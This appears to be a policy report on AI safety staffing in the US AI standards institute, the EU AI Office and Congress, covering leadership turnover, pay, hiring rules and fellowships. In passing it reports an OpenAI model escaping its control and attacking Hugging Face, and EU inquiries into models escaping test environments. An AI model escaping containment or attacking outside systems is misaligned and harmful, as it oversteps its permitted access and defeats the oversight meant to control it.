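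The episode made a move from Anthropic to the US government look risky to other researchers. If the administration treated employment at Anthropic as a disqualification, it would rule out nearly half of the safety researchers counted at the three leading labs in the 2025 census. There is no evidence of a formal ban, but someone who had to give up a well-paid job to apply would probably want more assurance than Burns received.

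### Chris Fall's three months

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office. He then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research. He knew government much better than Burns did, but he had not come from alignment research.

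The institute's work became urgent just as Fall took over, because the hacking ability of Mythos Preview had alarmed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fall's staff appear to have tested the technology a few days before it went offline. Officials briefed Fall on what it could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic.

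Even so, Transformer concluded that the institute's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Nobody was required to act on their results. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council argued for terms friendlier to industry. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also reported a clash between Bessent and Cairncross, the national cyber director.

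Congress seems to have seen senior officials, rather than the institute, as holding the power. On 3 August, a letter about access to AI models went to six senior officials in the White House and three departments, but not to the institute's acting director (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Senator Schiff's office, 2026).

Fall had resigned by then. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) broke the news on 20 July, and the Commerce Department confirmed it the same day. A department official told Axios (*Scoop*) that his appointment had always been temporary. In April the department had announced him as "the next Director" and talked about his leadership, and its statement to reporters did not mention a short term. Khanna's letter referred to reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. The first reports described a resignation, and Fall's reasons are not public.

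Arvind Raman, NIST's director, became acting head of the institute. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University and had joined NIST only three weeks earlier, so he was also learning to run an agency of several thousand people. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the post was still vacant, and the vacancy had by then lasted longer than Fall had held the job.

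### The second renaming and the White House

By October 2026 the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name does not show that the institute had started to study more distant risks.

The change came during a wider rebranding. On 29 September 2026, Trump held a meeting and lunch about AI at the White House. The text of NIST's *Super intelligence* topic page, first published in 2017, changed the following afternoon. It now describes NIST's work on standards, tests and guidelines as "super intelligence efforts". CBS News reported that Trump announced his Super Intelligence Force shortly after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies.

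The change in who oversaw the institute mattered more. On 12 October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, said that three unnamed senior officials from the institute would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his post, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the institute, according to a senior Commerce Department official. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with Commerce and said that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. In the same month Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI "czar", which gave another senior official a role in AI policy.

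In November, the Associated Press described a less formal arrangement. Two former officials said the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals against people who still worked there. It isn't clear whether the three officials had moved desks, changed employers or only started reporting to someone else.

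Critics fear that the institute will lose its independence. Officials close to the president could soften or suppress a finding that embarrassed a favoured company, and decisions about cyber attacks and biological weapons could become political. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could shape policy to benefit the public.

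Others think the move could help, because the institute might gain prominence and money if senior officials used its work more often. The events of June support this view, because the institute had tested an important model but other people decided what to do about it. An adviser who works directly with Kratsios or Cairncross has a better chance of taking part in the next such decision. The institute also has a part in the administration's framework for testing models before release, so its results could matter more than they did in the spring.

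The institute's independence was already limited, since it was still part of the Commerce Department when the White House reportedly removed Burns and administration officials stopped its reports. Secrecy is a stronger reason for concern than the loss of independence. When a testing body publishes its methods and findings, outside experts can notice if a later government statement doesn't match them. Without reports, they cannot tell whether the White House has listened to the institute, ignored it or changed its conclusions.

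### Did alarm over hacking reopen demand?

Officials wanted more technical staff in 2026, but much of the new work was in cybersecurity and went to agencies other than the institute. The executive order of 2 June gave the main tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering such jobs, notes that the order mentioned NIST only as a body to consult and that a companion memorandum on AI in national security left out the Commerce Department. Horizon, a nonprofit that places experts in government, launched its own emergency fellowship at the same time.

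The order directed the personnel office to hire more cybersecurity specialists through Tech Force, a programme that has brought technologists into government for fixed terms since 2025. The memorandum called for a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government could vet in advance and call on when needed. Fixed terms would suit a researcher who wanted to return to a lab. But much of the testing would be secret, which would limit what applicants could learn about the job and what employees could say about it afterwards.

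Alignment researchers are not the most obvious candidates for this work. Horizon thinks that people who know both AI and cybersecurity are extremely scarce, but that someone who knows AI well could learn cybersecurity quickly. The NSA's AI Security Center works with the institute on evaluations, and a person who has spent years looking for weaknesses in a model's safeguards might fit in easily there, though a theorist might not. Meanwhile, CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, and some AI specialists had just left the national cyber director's small office.

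Congress took a growing interest in the institute itself. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the institute into law. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring its old abbreviation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate law.

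Obernolte thought even this was too little. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say exactly how much the institute needed. Transformer's explanation was that House rules prevented the committee from going above $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum.

| Annual funding | Amount |
|---|---|
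| US institute, from Congress, 2026 | $10 million |
| US institute, including half of a two-year government loan | about $15 million |
| House bill | $20 million |
| UK institute, 2026 | about $89 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |

Published comparisons with the British budget differ because only some include the loan, which comes from a federal fund for modernising technology. The Associated Press counted only the money from Congress and put the British budget at about eight times the American one. Transformer included the loan and put it at almost six times.

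An extra $10 million would pay for about 67 people at the middle of the institute's 2024 salary range, if all of it went to salaries. The bill would prevent the institute from hiring that many, because it caps the number of "critical technical experts" the institute could hire. Obernolte also proposed an amendment to remove this cap and again withdrew it.

The White House agreed that the institute needed help. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said people able to test advanced models could easily earn more in private companies, so the government had to make "tours of duty" attractive to them. Obernolte told the hearing that a new incident made the matter more urgent. OpenAI had disclosed that week that one of its models had escaped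 its control and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools.

OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, also asked policymakers to give the institute more funding and support. A lab has an interest in dealing with one expert office it already knows, particularly if the alternative is an intelligence agency. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not said how it would check that they complied. The institute would be a natural choice to check compliance, but it would need more staff.

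Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that nothing might happen for a while, until some frightening event suddenly made politicians want a stronger institute. This resembles the idea of a policy window, and suggests that the alarm of 2026 had only partly opened one. Legal status would make it harder for a later president to abolish the institute and might reassure potential applicants, but it would not by itself stop a White House from removing a director after four days. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

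## Why did the EU AI Office struggle to hire?

The EU AI Office struggled to hire technical staff mainly because it paid far less than AI companies, took months to appoint people and recruited almost entirely among EU citizens. It still grew from about 85 people in late 2024 to 145 in July 2026, but only 38 of the 145 worked in its safety unit. That unit can use legal powers that the British and American institutes lack.

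### What the office does

The European Commission set up the office in 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its staff develop ways to evaluate general-purpose models, decide which models pose "systemic risks" and investigate suspected breaches. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and AI "for societal good", so fewer people can supervise the labs than the office employs in total.

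*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Act lets the office put pressure on a company in stages. Officials can first demand documents, such as test reports and summaries of training data. If those aren't enough, they can examine the model and ask for its source code. They can also order the company to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market. A company that breaks the rules on models, withholds information or refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

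The AI Office can demand access to a model once it is on sale in Europe, whereas British ministers could only lobby for access when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute in September 2026. The Office has less power before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the Act generally exempts testing at that stage. It was therefore unclear how far the law covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026.

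To use these powers, the office needs people who know how companies train and test models. Suppose a developer reports, based on its own tests, that its model can't help a beginner make a dangerous virus. A lawyer can check that the report covers everything the Act requires, but someone who has run such tests is more likely to notice that the company stopped them too early or used a weaker version of the model. Technical knowledge also helps officials write good rules. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, gave the example of deciding how much computing power should bring a model under stricter rules.

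### The technical staff

Law was speaking to Transformer, whose article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* is the fullest public account of the problem. It names three technical hires in the safety unit: Jan Brauner, the unit's first member, who came from the University of Oxford and RAND; Simon Möller, from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz, from the UK institute.

Transformer lists their former employers but not what they worked on there, so it is hard to tell how many of the three count as technical safety researchers. Google and RAND both employ many people who have never studied AI safety, and even the UK institute has policy and operations staff.

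The Commission also recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the office in two rounds in 2024. The UK institute, which had started a year earlier, reported about 90 technical staff in August 2025.

### Obstacles to recruitment

Jobs advertised in 2025 paid between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. EU staff pay little tax, which makes these salaries better than they look. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but couldn't compete for AI experts. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the Commission's pay scales are rigid, so managers have little room to improve an offer for an outstanding candidate.

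Pay can't be the whole explanation, because the UK institute also paid a small fraction of what the labs did and still hired faster. One difference was that hiring in Brussels took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI and helps to fund Transformer's publisher.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment call for jobs in 2027, shows why hiring can be slow. Applicants must register in the EU's recruitment database and fill in a separate form for the AI Office. Officials keep the forms and search them whenever a post becomes free. They may then invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both, but passing doesn't guarantee an offer. The deadline was 8 September 2026, so even a successful applicant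 would probably wait almost four months to start. The Commission can extend contracts to a total of six years, but the first lasts only one year, so someone with a secure job at a university or lab might reasonably hesitate to apply.

Applicants for these jobs must also be EU citizens and know two of the EU's official languages. The citizenship rule excludes Xander Davies, the American who leads the UK institute's red team, and any British researcher at Google DeepMind in London who isn't also a citizen of an EU country.

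EU institutions can make exceptions to the citizenship rule, but doing so has become politically difficult. Kroet (2025) recalls in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that in 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief economist for competition cases. The Commission pointed out that the rules allowed this under certain conditions, but she withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron. When the Commission later looked for a scientist to advise the AI Office, it said it would prefer a European.

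Managers also felt pressure to spread jobs among the 27 member countries. Baneth doubted there was a formal quota and thought it more likely that politicians wanted a mix of nationalities. Transformer reported that the pressure had slowed hiring further, but gave no example of a candidate who lost a job because of it, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Even without such pressure, the office would have few candidates to choose from, and a larger budget would not quickly change that. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, called the pool of AI specialists with European nationality "very small". Many had moved to the United States for higher pay, and others preferred to live in cities with more AI companies, such as London, Paris or Amsterdam.

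These obstacles compound. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people in the world could do a certain job. Of these, 300 are EU citizens, 60 of those would move to Brussels, 30 of those would also accept the pay, and only 15 of those are still available when an offer arrives. The numbers are invented, but they show how several ordinary restrictions can leave an employer with hardly any candidates.

### The empty leadership posts

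The office had no head of AI safety for its first 18 months. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the job had gone to Delescluse. His background was two decades in digital policy, so he does not count as an alignment researcher who moved into government.

The Commission took even longer to find a lead scientific adviser, who would guide the testing of general-purpose models. MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that it had looked among its own staff. Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that EU institutions were very unlikely to employ a suitable scientist already. They also expected good researchers to be less willing to join an office without a well-qualified leader. They noted that Britain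 and the United States had hired people from DeepMind and OpenAI.

The Commission advertised the adviser's post at the end of 2024 and received dozens of applications. A year later it was still empty. By then the EU's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply, and the office had finished the code of practice that companies can use to comply with them.

The AI Office has since filled the post of Lead Scientific Advisor, appointing Alessandro Abate, a professor of verification and control. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* says only that the appointment came as the EU was starting to enforce the Act, which suggests the summer or autumn of 2026. Researchers in verification and control use mathematics to check that a system stays within set limits and to keep it there. Much of their work deals with systems that behave partly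 at random, including autonomous machines and AI. The field has a similar aim to some alignment research but comes from a different tradition, so Abate is a borderline case for the count.

The AI Office appointed a policy specialist to run its safety unit, which wasn't necessarily a mistake. The UK institute's first director, Ollie Ilott, was also a career civil servant, but he had well-known scientists as research directors within months. The AI Office, by contrast, had neither a permanent head of safety nor a lead scientist for its first year and a half.

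### Staffing in 2026

In an article calling for a much larger AI Office, Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked on the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) has the most detailed later figures, which came from a Commission official.

| Date | Whole office | Staff working on the Act | Source |
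|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | about 85 | about 30 | Voss |
| May 2025 | 100 | – | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | – | Transformer |
| July 2026 | 145 | 38 in AI safety, 34 in regulation and compliance | Soares |

The office grew more slowly than planned. In autumn 2025 it wanted to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, to reach about 160. Seven months after that deadline it was still about 15 short.

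Published figures for the safety unit's staff range from 36 to "over 40". *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the lower figure, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave Parliament the higher one earlier that year. A few arrivals and departures could explain the difference.

Reports also disagreed about how soon the office would get more staff. On 31 July, McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU was adding 38 people to the office. But the Commission had only proposed these jobs, as Soares had explained the day before, and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The recruitment call, which mentions about 40 jobs and probably refers to the same expansion, let the Commission delay or cancel the hiring if the money didn't arrive. The European Parliament approved the budget in November,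 according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026), but the Commission does not appear to have announced whether the budget covers the new posts.

Even if it does, few of the 40 may go to alignment researchers. The call is also for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. It divides technology specialists into ten groups, and only the one for AI safety mentions alignment and interpretability. Other groups cover subjects such as computer hardware, auditing and economic forecasting.

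The office's workload was also growing. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that a law that took effect on 27 July made the office solely responsible for supervising AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, such as a lab's chatbot. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* had reported a plan to hire 53 people for this centralised enforcement and for a scheme that lets companies try out AI products under supervision. That is 15 more than the Commission proposed in July 2026, though the two figures may not cover the same jobs.

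### Does the office have enough scientists?

Voss wanted more than 200 people working on the Act in 2025. The research group Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The safety and compliance units had 72 people between them in July 2026, and filling all 38 proposed posts would bring them to 110. The Commission could reach either target by hiring lawyers, but Petropoulos and Reddel thought the office lacked scientists good enough to judge the most advanced models.

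After Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Pisonero Hernández reported that Virkkunen replied by giving the size of the safety unit and adding that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was helping the Commission. Her answer implied that the office could cope, but she didn't estimate how many experts the work required. The Commission later asked for 38 more people to "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks", which suggests that it didn't think the existing staff were enough.

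The Commission can draw on scientists outside the office. In June 2026 it appointed 60 independent experts to a panel for two-year terms, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that by October, ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre were testing Chinese models alongside American and European ones.

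With this help, the office began enforcement quickly. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. That autumn the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from test environments. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* shows that the outside experts contributed questions. The companies had to list every such escape, state whether it had affected the EU and explain what they had changed afterwards.

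Checking a company's answers is harder than writing the questions. If a company says its test environments are now secure, someone has to read its technical records and perhaps repeat its tests. The office can appoint members of the panel to evaluate a model, but Christoph warns that few independent experts anywhere are qualified to do this. In October, Voss was still dissatisfied, saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

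Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, thought the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Its staffing supports her view. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the code of practice. Dividing the safety unit's 38 people equally among them would give each company one or two people, while concentrating on five companies would give each seven or eight, enough for a small team with different specialities. But that would leave almost nobody to watch the other 22, or developers such as Meta that never signed.

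## How did researchers reach legislative offices?

Most technical experts who went to work in the US Congress got there through placement fellowships, because few offices can afford to hire one. The fellowships brought in engineers, data scientists and some machine learning researchers, but hardly any alignment researchers. At the state level, alignment researchers mostly advised and campaigned from outside the legislatures, most visibly for SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that failed in 2024.

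### What a technical adviser does

Members of Congress vote on everything from farming to defence, so they have little time for any one technical subject. In Stanford University's *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy*, a legislative fellow in Senator John Hickenlooper's office recalls giving the senator three-minute briefings. The fellow also wrote memos that turned long technical papers into specific steps the senator could take, such as changing a budget or a deadline.

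Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, worked on Senator Mark Kelly's personal staff until August 2024. She told Oregon State University that she attended hearings, checked proposed bills for technical problems and asked federal agencies where they needed more money or new laws. According to 80,000 Hours, committee staff specialise more than personal staff and do more of the drafting, so committee jobs offer more influence over AI law and are harder to get.

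Technical advice matters most when a bill has to define which models it covers. Many bills use the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. For a typical language model, a rough formula is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models above that level. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. A model one-fifth the size, trained on the same data, would therefore cross the European threshold but not the American one.

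An adviser can make this calculation for a member and explain its limits. Better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold over time. The member still has to decide whether to accept that or lower the threshold and burden smaller companies.

### Why offices rarely hire one

A member of the House runs their office from a single allowance, as the Congressional Research Service's *Members' Representational Allowance* (2026) explains. Members can spend it largely as they like, but hiring an AI specialist leaves less money for the staff who answer constituents' letters and follow every other area of policy.

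Noveck (2025) told Congress that its committees had about 40% fewer staff than in 1980, and that the agencies that advise it had lost 45% of their expertise since the mid-1970s. More than a quarter of the legislative branch's budget went to the Capitol Police and building renovation.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and the office explained complex technologies to lawmakers for more than two decades, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Congress stopped funding it in 1995. In March 2026, Wilson (2026) asked lawmakers to set up a new technology support office, C-TECH, arguing that earlier shortages of expertise had led Congress to create its research and budget offices. Without such an office, members depend heavily on temporary staff paid by others.

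### How the fellowships work

TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service run two of the main programmes. Travis Moore founded TechCongress after struggling to find experts on technology questions while working for a House Democrat, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Horizon's programme began in 2022 inside Open Philanthropy and then became a separate nonprofit.

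Applicants don't need experience in policy. Open Philanthropy asked applicants for its 2023 fellowships to submit a CV, short answers about their motivation and an essay of up to 500 words, according to its *Technology Policy Fellowship*. Applicants for congressional placements also needed several years' professional experience and proven expertise in a field such as AI. Permanent residents could apply as well as citizens, so the programme was open to some researchers who couldn't take most federal jobs. TechCongress typically receives 200 to 300 applications in each round, Moore said in New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*. A class of 16 would be 5 to 8% of those applicants.

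Successful applicants then learn how Washington works. Horizon's training takes about ten weeks and is part-time and mostly online, so people can keep their jobs. Under Open Philanthropy, fellows bound for Congress trained full-time in Washington for three weeks. TechCongress's training also lasts three weeks. According to TechCongress (2026), that year's fellows studied which committees control which subjects, practised writing memos and learned how to plan a hearing.

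Fellows in these programmes find host offices through mutual interviews, which took TechCongress's 2026 class most of February and March. Open Philanthropy warned that anyone who failed to find a host would have to leave the programme, but all 15 people in its first class found one.

Horizon pays its fellows, while the host office supervises them and decides what they work on, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year plus help with health insurance. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he didn't want the pay to be so high that it attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. For 2027 Horizon offered between $78,000 and more than $190,000, so its best-paid fellows would earn about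 as much as the US institute's technical staff could in 2024. TechCongress has different backers, including the Hewlett Foundation and the Packard Foundation. Packard made two grants of $450,000, in 2023 and 2026, according to its *TechCongress Foundation*.

Horizon's placements last one or two years, and TechCongress's last about one. Some fellows then get permanent jobs. By December 2025, 35 of the 130 people TechCongress had placed, or 27%, had become full-time congressional staff, according to TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). The Hewlett Foundation will consider TechCongress a success when both parties hire enough technical staff to make the programme unnecessary.

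### How many were alignment researchers?

Horizon has grown quickly, but most of its fellows don't work in Congress. Its first two classes had 15 and 20 people, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing a class of 35, its largest, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate* advertisement. A count published in 2025 found only 15 Horizon fellows in congressional offices, which would be fewer than one in five of those placed by early 2026.

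Neither programme publishes the share of fellows with a technical AI background, but the fellows' biographies allow a rough count. In the 2022 class that Open Philanthropy announced, five of the 15 had studied or researched AI or machine learning at graduate level. None of the five went to Congress. The two fellows who did were Max Katz, an astrophysicist from the chip company NVIDIA, and Julia Pan, who had helped technology startups sell to the government.

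TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists 16 people. Four had built machine learning tools, worked as data scientists or specialised in AI during a doctorate. Another four had worked on AI in other ways, such as managing products or planning strategy. The share of fellows with technical AI experience is 25% if only the first group counts and 50% if both do.

A third programme aimed more directly at AI experts. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed six scientists, including Wagstaff, in Senate offices. They came from universities, federal agencies and companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). Wood (2025) reports that more than 230 people competed for six AI fellowships in Congress that began in September 2025.

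The public record shows no established alignment researcher on the staff of a member or committee of Congress. The nearest case is Michael Gerovitch, whose research as a student at MIT included interpretability and robustness. He interned with a House Science subcommittee, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Michael Gerovitch*. Hadrien Pouget, from Open Philanthropy's first class, had researched machine learning at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI, but he went to a think tank and started before ChatGPT's release. Junior staff often have no public biography, so others may have served unnoticed. Even so, legislative offices probably account for a small share of the 5 to 20 people estimated earlier for executive and legislative offices.

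The work itself may partly explain this. A fellow in Representative Matt Van Epps's office covers space, cybersecurity, energy, financial services and education, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. An alignment researcher in a post like that would do no research and would rarely use their specialist knowledge, whereas they could do both at a safety institute.

### The dispute over who pays

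In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the evidence. Three senators were preparing AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and each of them had one of these fellows working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing for AI companies. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI, though Lazzaro doesn't say whether the fellow had done safety research there. Other fellows worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

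Critics feared the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards long-term dangers and away from rules on the harms AI was already causing. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and was now paying people who worked on AI law.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and their hosts choose the work, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. He added that former employees of AI companies were sometimes among the companies' sharpest critics. The complaint returned in 2025, when Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner for its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that the arrangement was a conflict of interest. Horizon answered that its fellows and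 donors held a wide range of political views. By the newspaper's count, nine of the 15 congressional fellows had worked for Republicans, which supports part of that reply.

Open Philanthropy had published the names and hosts of its first 15 fellows in 2022, including Katz, who worked in the office of Martin Heinrich, one of Schumer's three partners. Lazzaro went too far in calling the influence covert, but a constituent reading a senator's bill would not have known that a foundation had paid one of the people advising on it.

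Fellows could not vote or introduce a bill, and TechCongress' *Congressional Innovation Fellow* (2026) specifies that its fellows report to a senior member of staff. They influenced decisions by preparing them for others to make. Open Philanthropy's description of the job included drafting legislation and preparing for hearings. A fellow who suggests a definition or recommends a witness can affect the result, especially if nobody else in the office understands the subject well enough to object.

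The foundation could also affect what Congress heard without instructing the fellows. It designed the programme for people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, so it was likely to select people who already shared some of its concerns. Zwetsloot's assurances about independence don't address this. But he said that one fellow's work included checking AI tools for unfair treatment, the kind of present harm that critics wanted Congress to deal with.

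No published evidence shows that a fellow changed a member's position. The Examiner's best example was Senator Jim Banks's bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks had a Horizon fellow, but his office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China, as do many Republicans who care about national security. Blumenthal, whose office had a former OpenAI employee, proposed a licensing plan that never became law.

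Open Philanthropy spent almost $3 million on the first class of fellows, a small sum by Washington's standards. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on lobbying in 2022. Spending alone understates the fellows' influence, because they have daily access that lobbyists lack. The evidence supports a worry about who frames policy questions for Congress, but it does not show that a foundation controlled how those questions were answered.

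### State legislatures and SB 1047

States can act faster than Congress, and 80,000 Hours considers state jobs less competitive. A few technologists have worked in state legislative offices. Katherine Jin, who co-founded a biotechnology company, advised a New York state senator and led revisions of AI legislation before joining TechCongress's 2026 class. Alignment researchers mostly tried to influence state bills from outside these offices.

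The clearest example is SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. One of SB 1047's sponsors was the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit that had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

The final bill covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties and cyber attacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

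Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio publicly supported the bill, while other prominent AI scientists, including Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, warned that it would hold back research and freely available models. OpenAI opposed it and wanted federal rules instead. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August Wiener accepted several of them, dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged the governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign it.

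Both chambers passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law based on models' size and cost could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Supporters reasonably answered that new dangers were most likely to appear first in the largest models and that a high threshold protected startups. Researchers had helped to shape the bill and get it through the legislature, but experts disagreed about it, and Newsom could choose whose advice to follow.

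Newsom then asked Li and other academics for advice on a different approach. In their 2025 report, they favoured openness about safety practices. Wiener drew on the report for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
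| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plans | Required, with outside audits and a way to shut models down | Developers must publish them | Developers must publish them |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

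The two laws require much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. They mainly make companies disclose what they do, and don't require outside audits or a means of shutting a model down. The main duties depend on a company's revenue, which is easier to check than the cost of training, but a new company with a dangerous model and few customers would be exempt. 80,000 Hours warns that Congress could override state laws, which would undo much of this work.

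### How demand changed after 2025

Congressional offices still wanted technical help after Trump returned to office, but often on subjects far from alignment. TechCongress's 2026 fellows worked on chip exports, data centres, energy, privacy and children's safety online. Several worked on AI more generally, but none of the published descriptions mentions alignment or loss of control.

Researchers also gained a more clearly Republican route into policy. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. In August 2026, it held a workshop with the Horizon Institute for Public Service where people changing careers could meet hiring managers (*AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop*, 2026).

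The most urgent recruitment was for the executive branch. In June 2026, Horizon launched the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, an emergency programme that moves experienced people into federal offices as soon as possible but does not place anyone in Congress. TechCongress also has a separate programme for federal agencies, now called the *AI Security Fellowship*. An earlier version of the programme's page called it "AI Safety", and its fellows still help write technical guidelines for AI safety.

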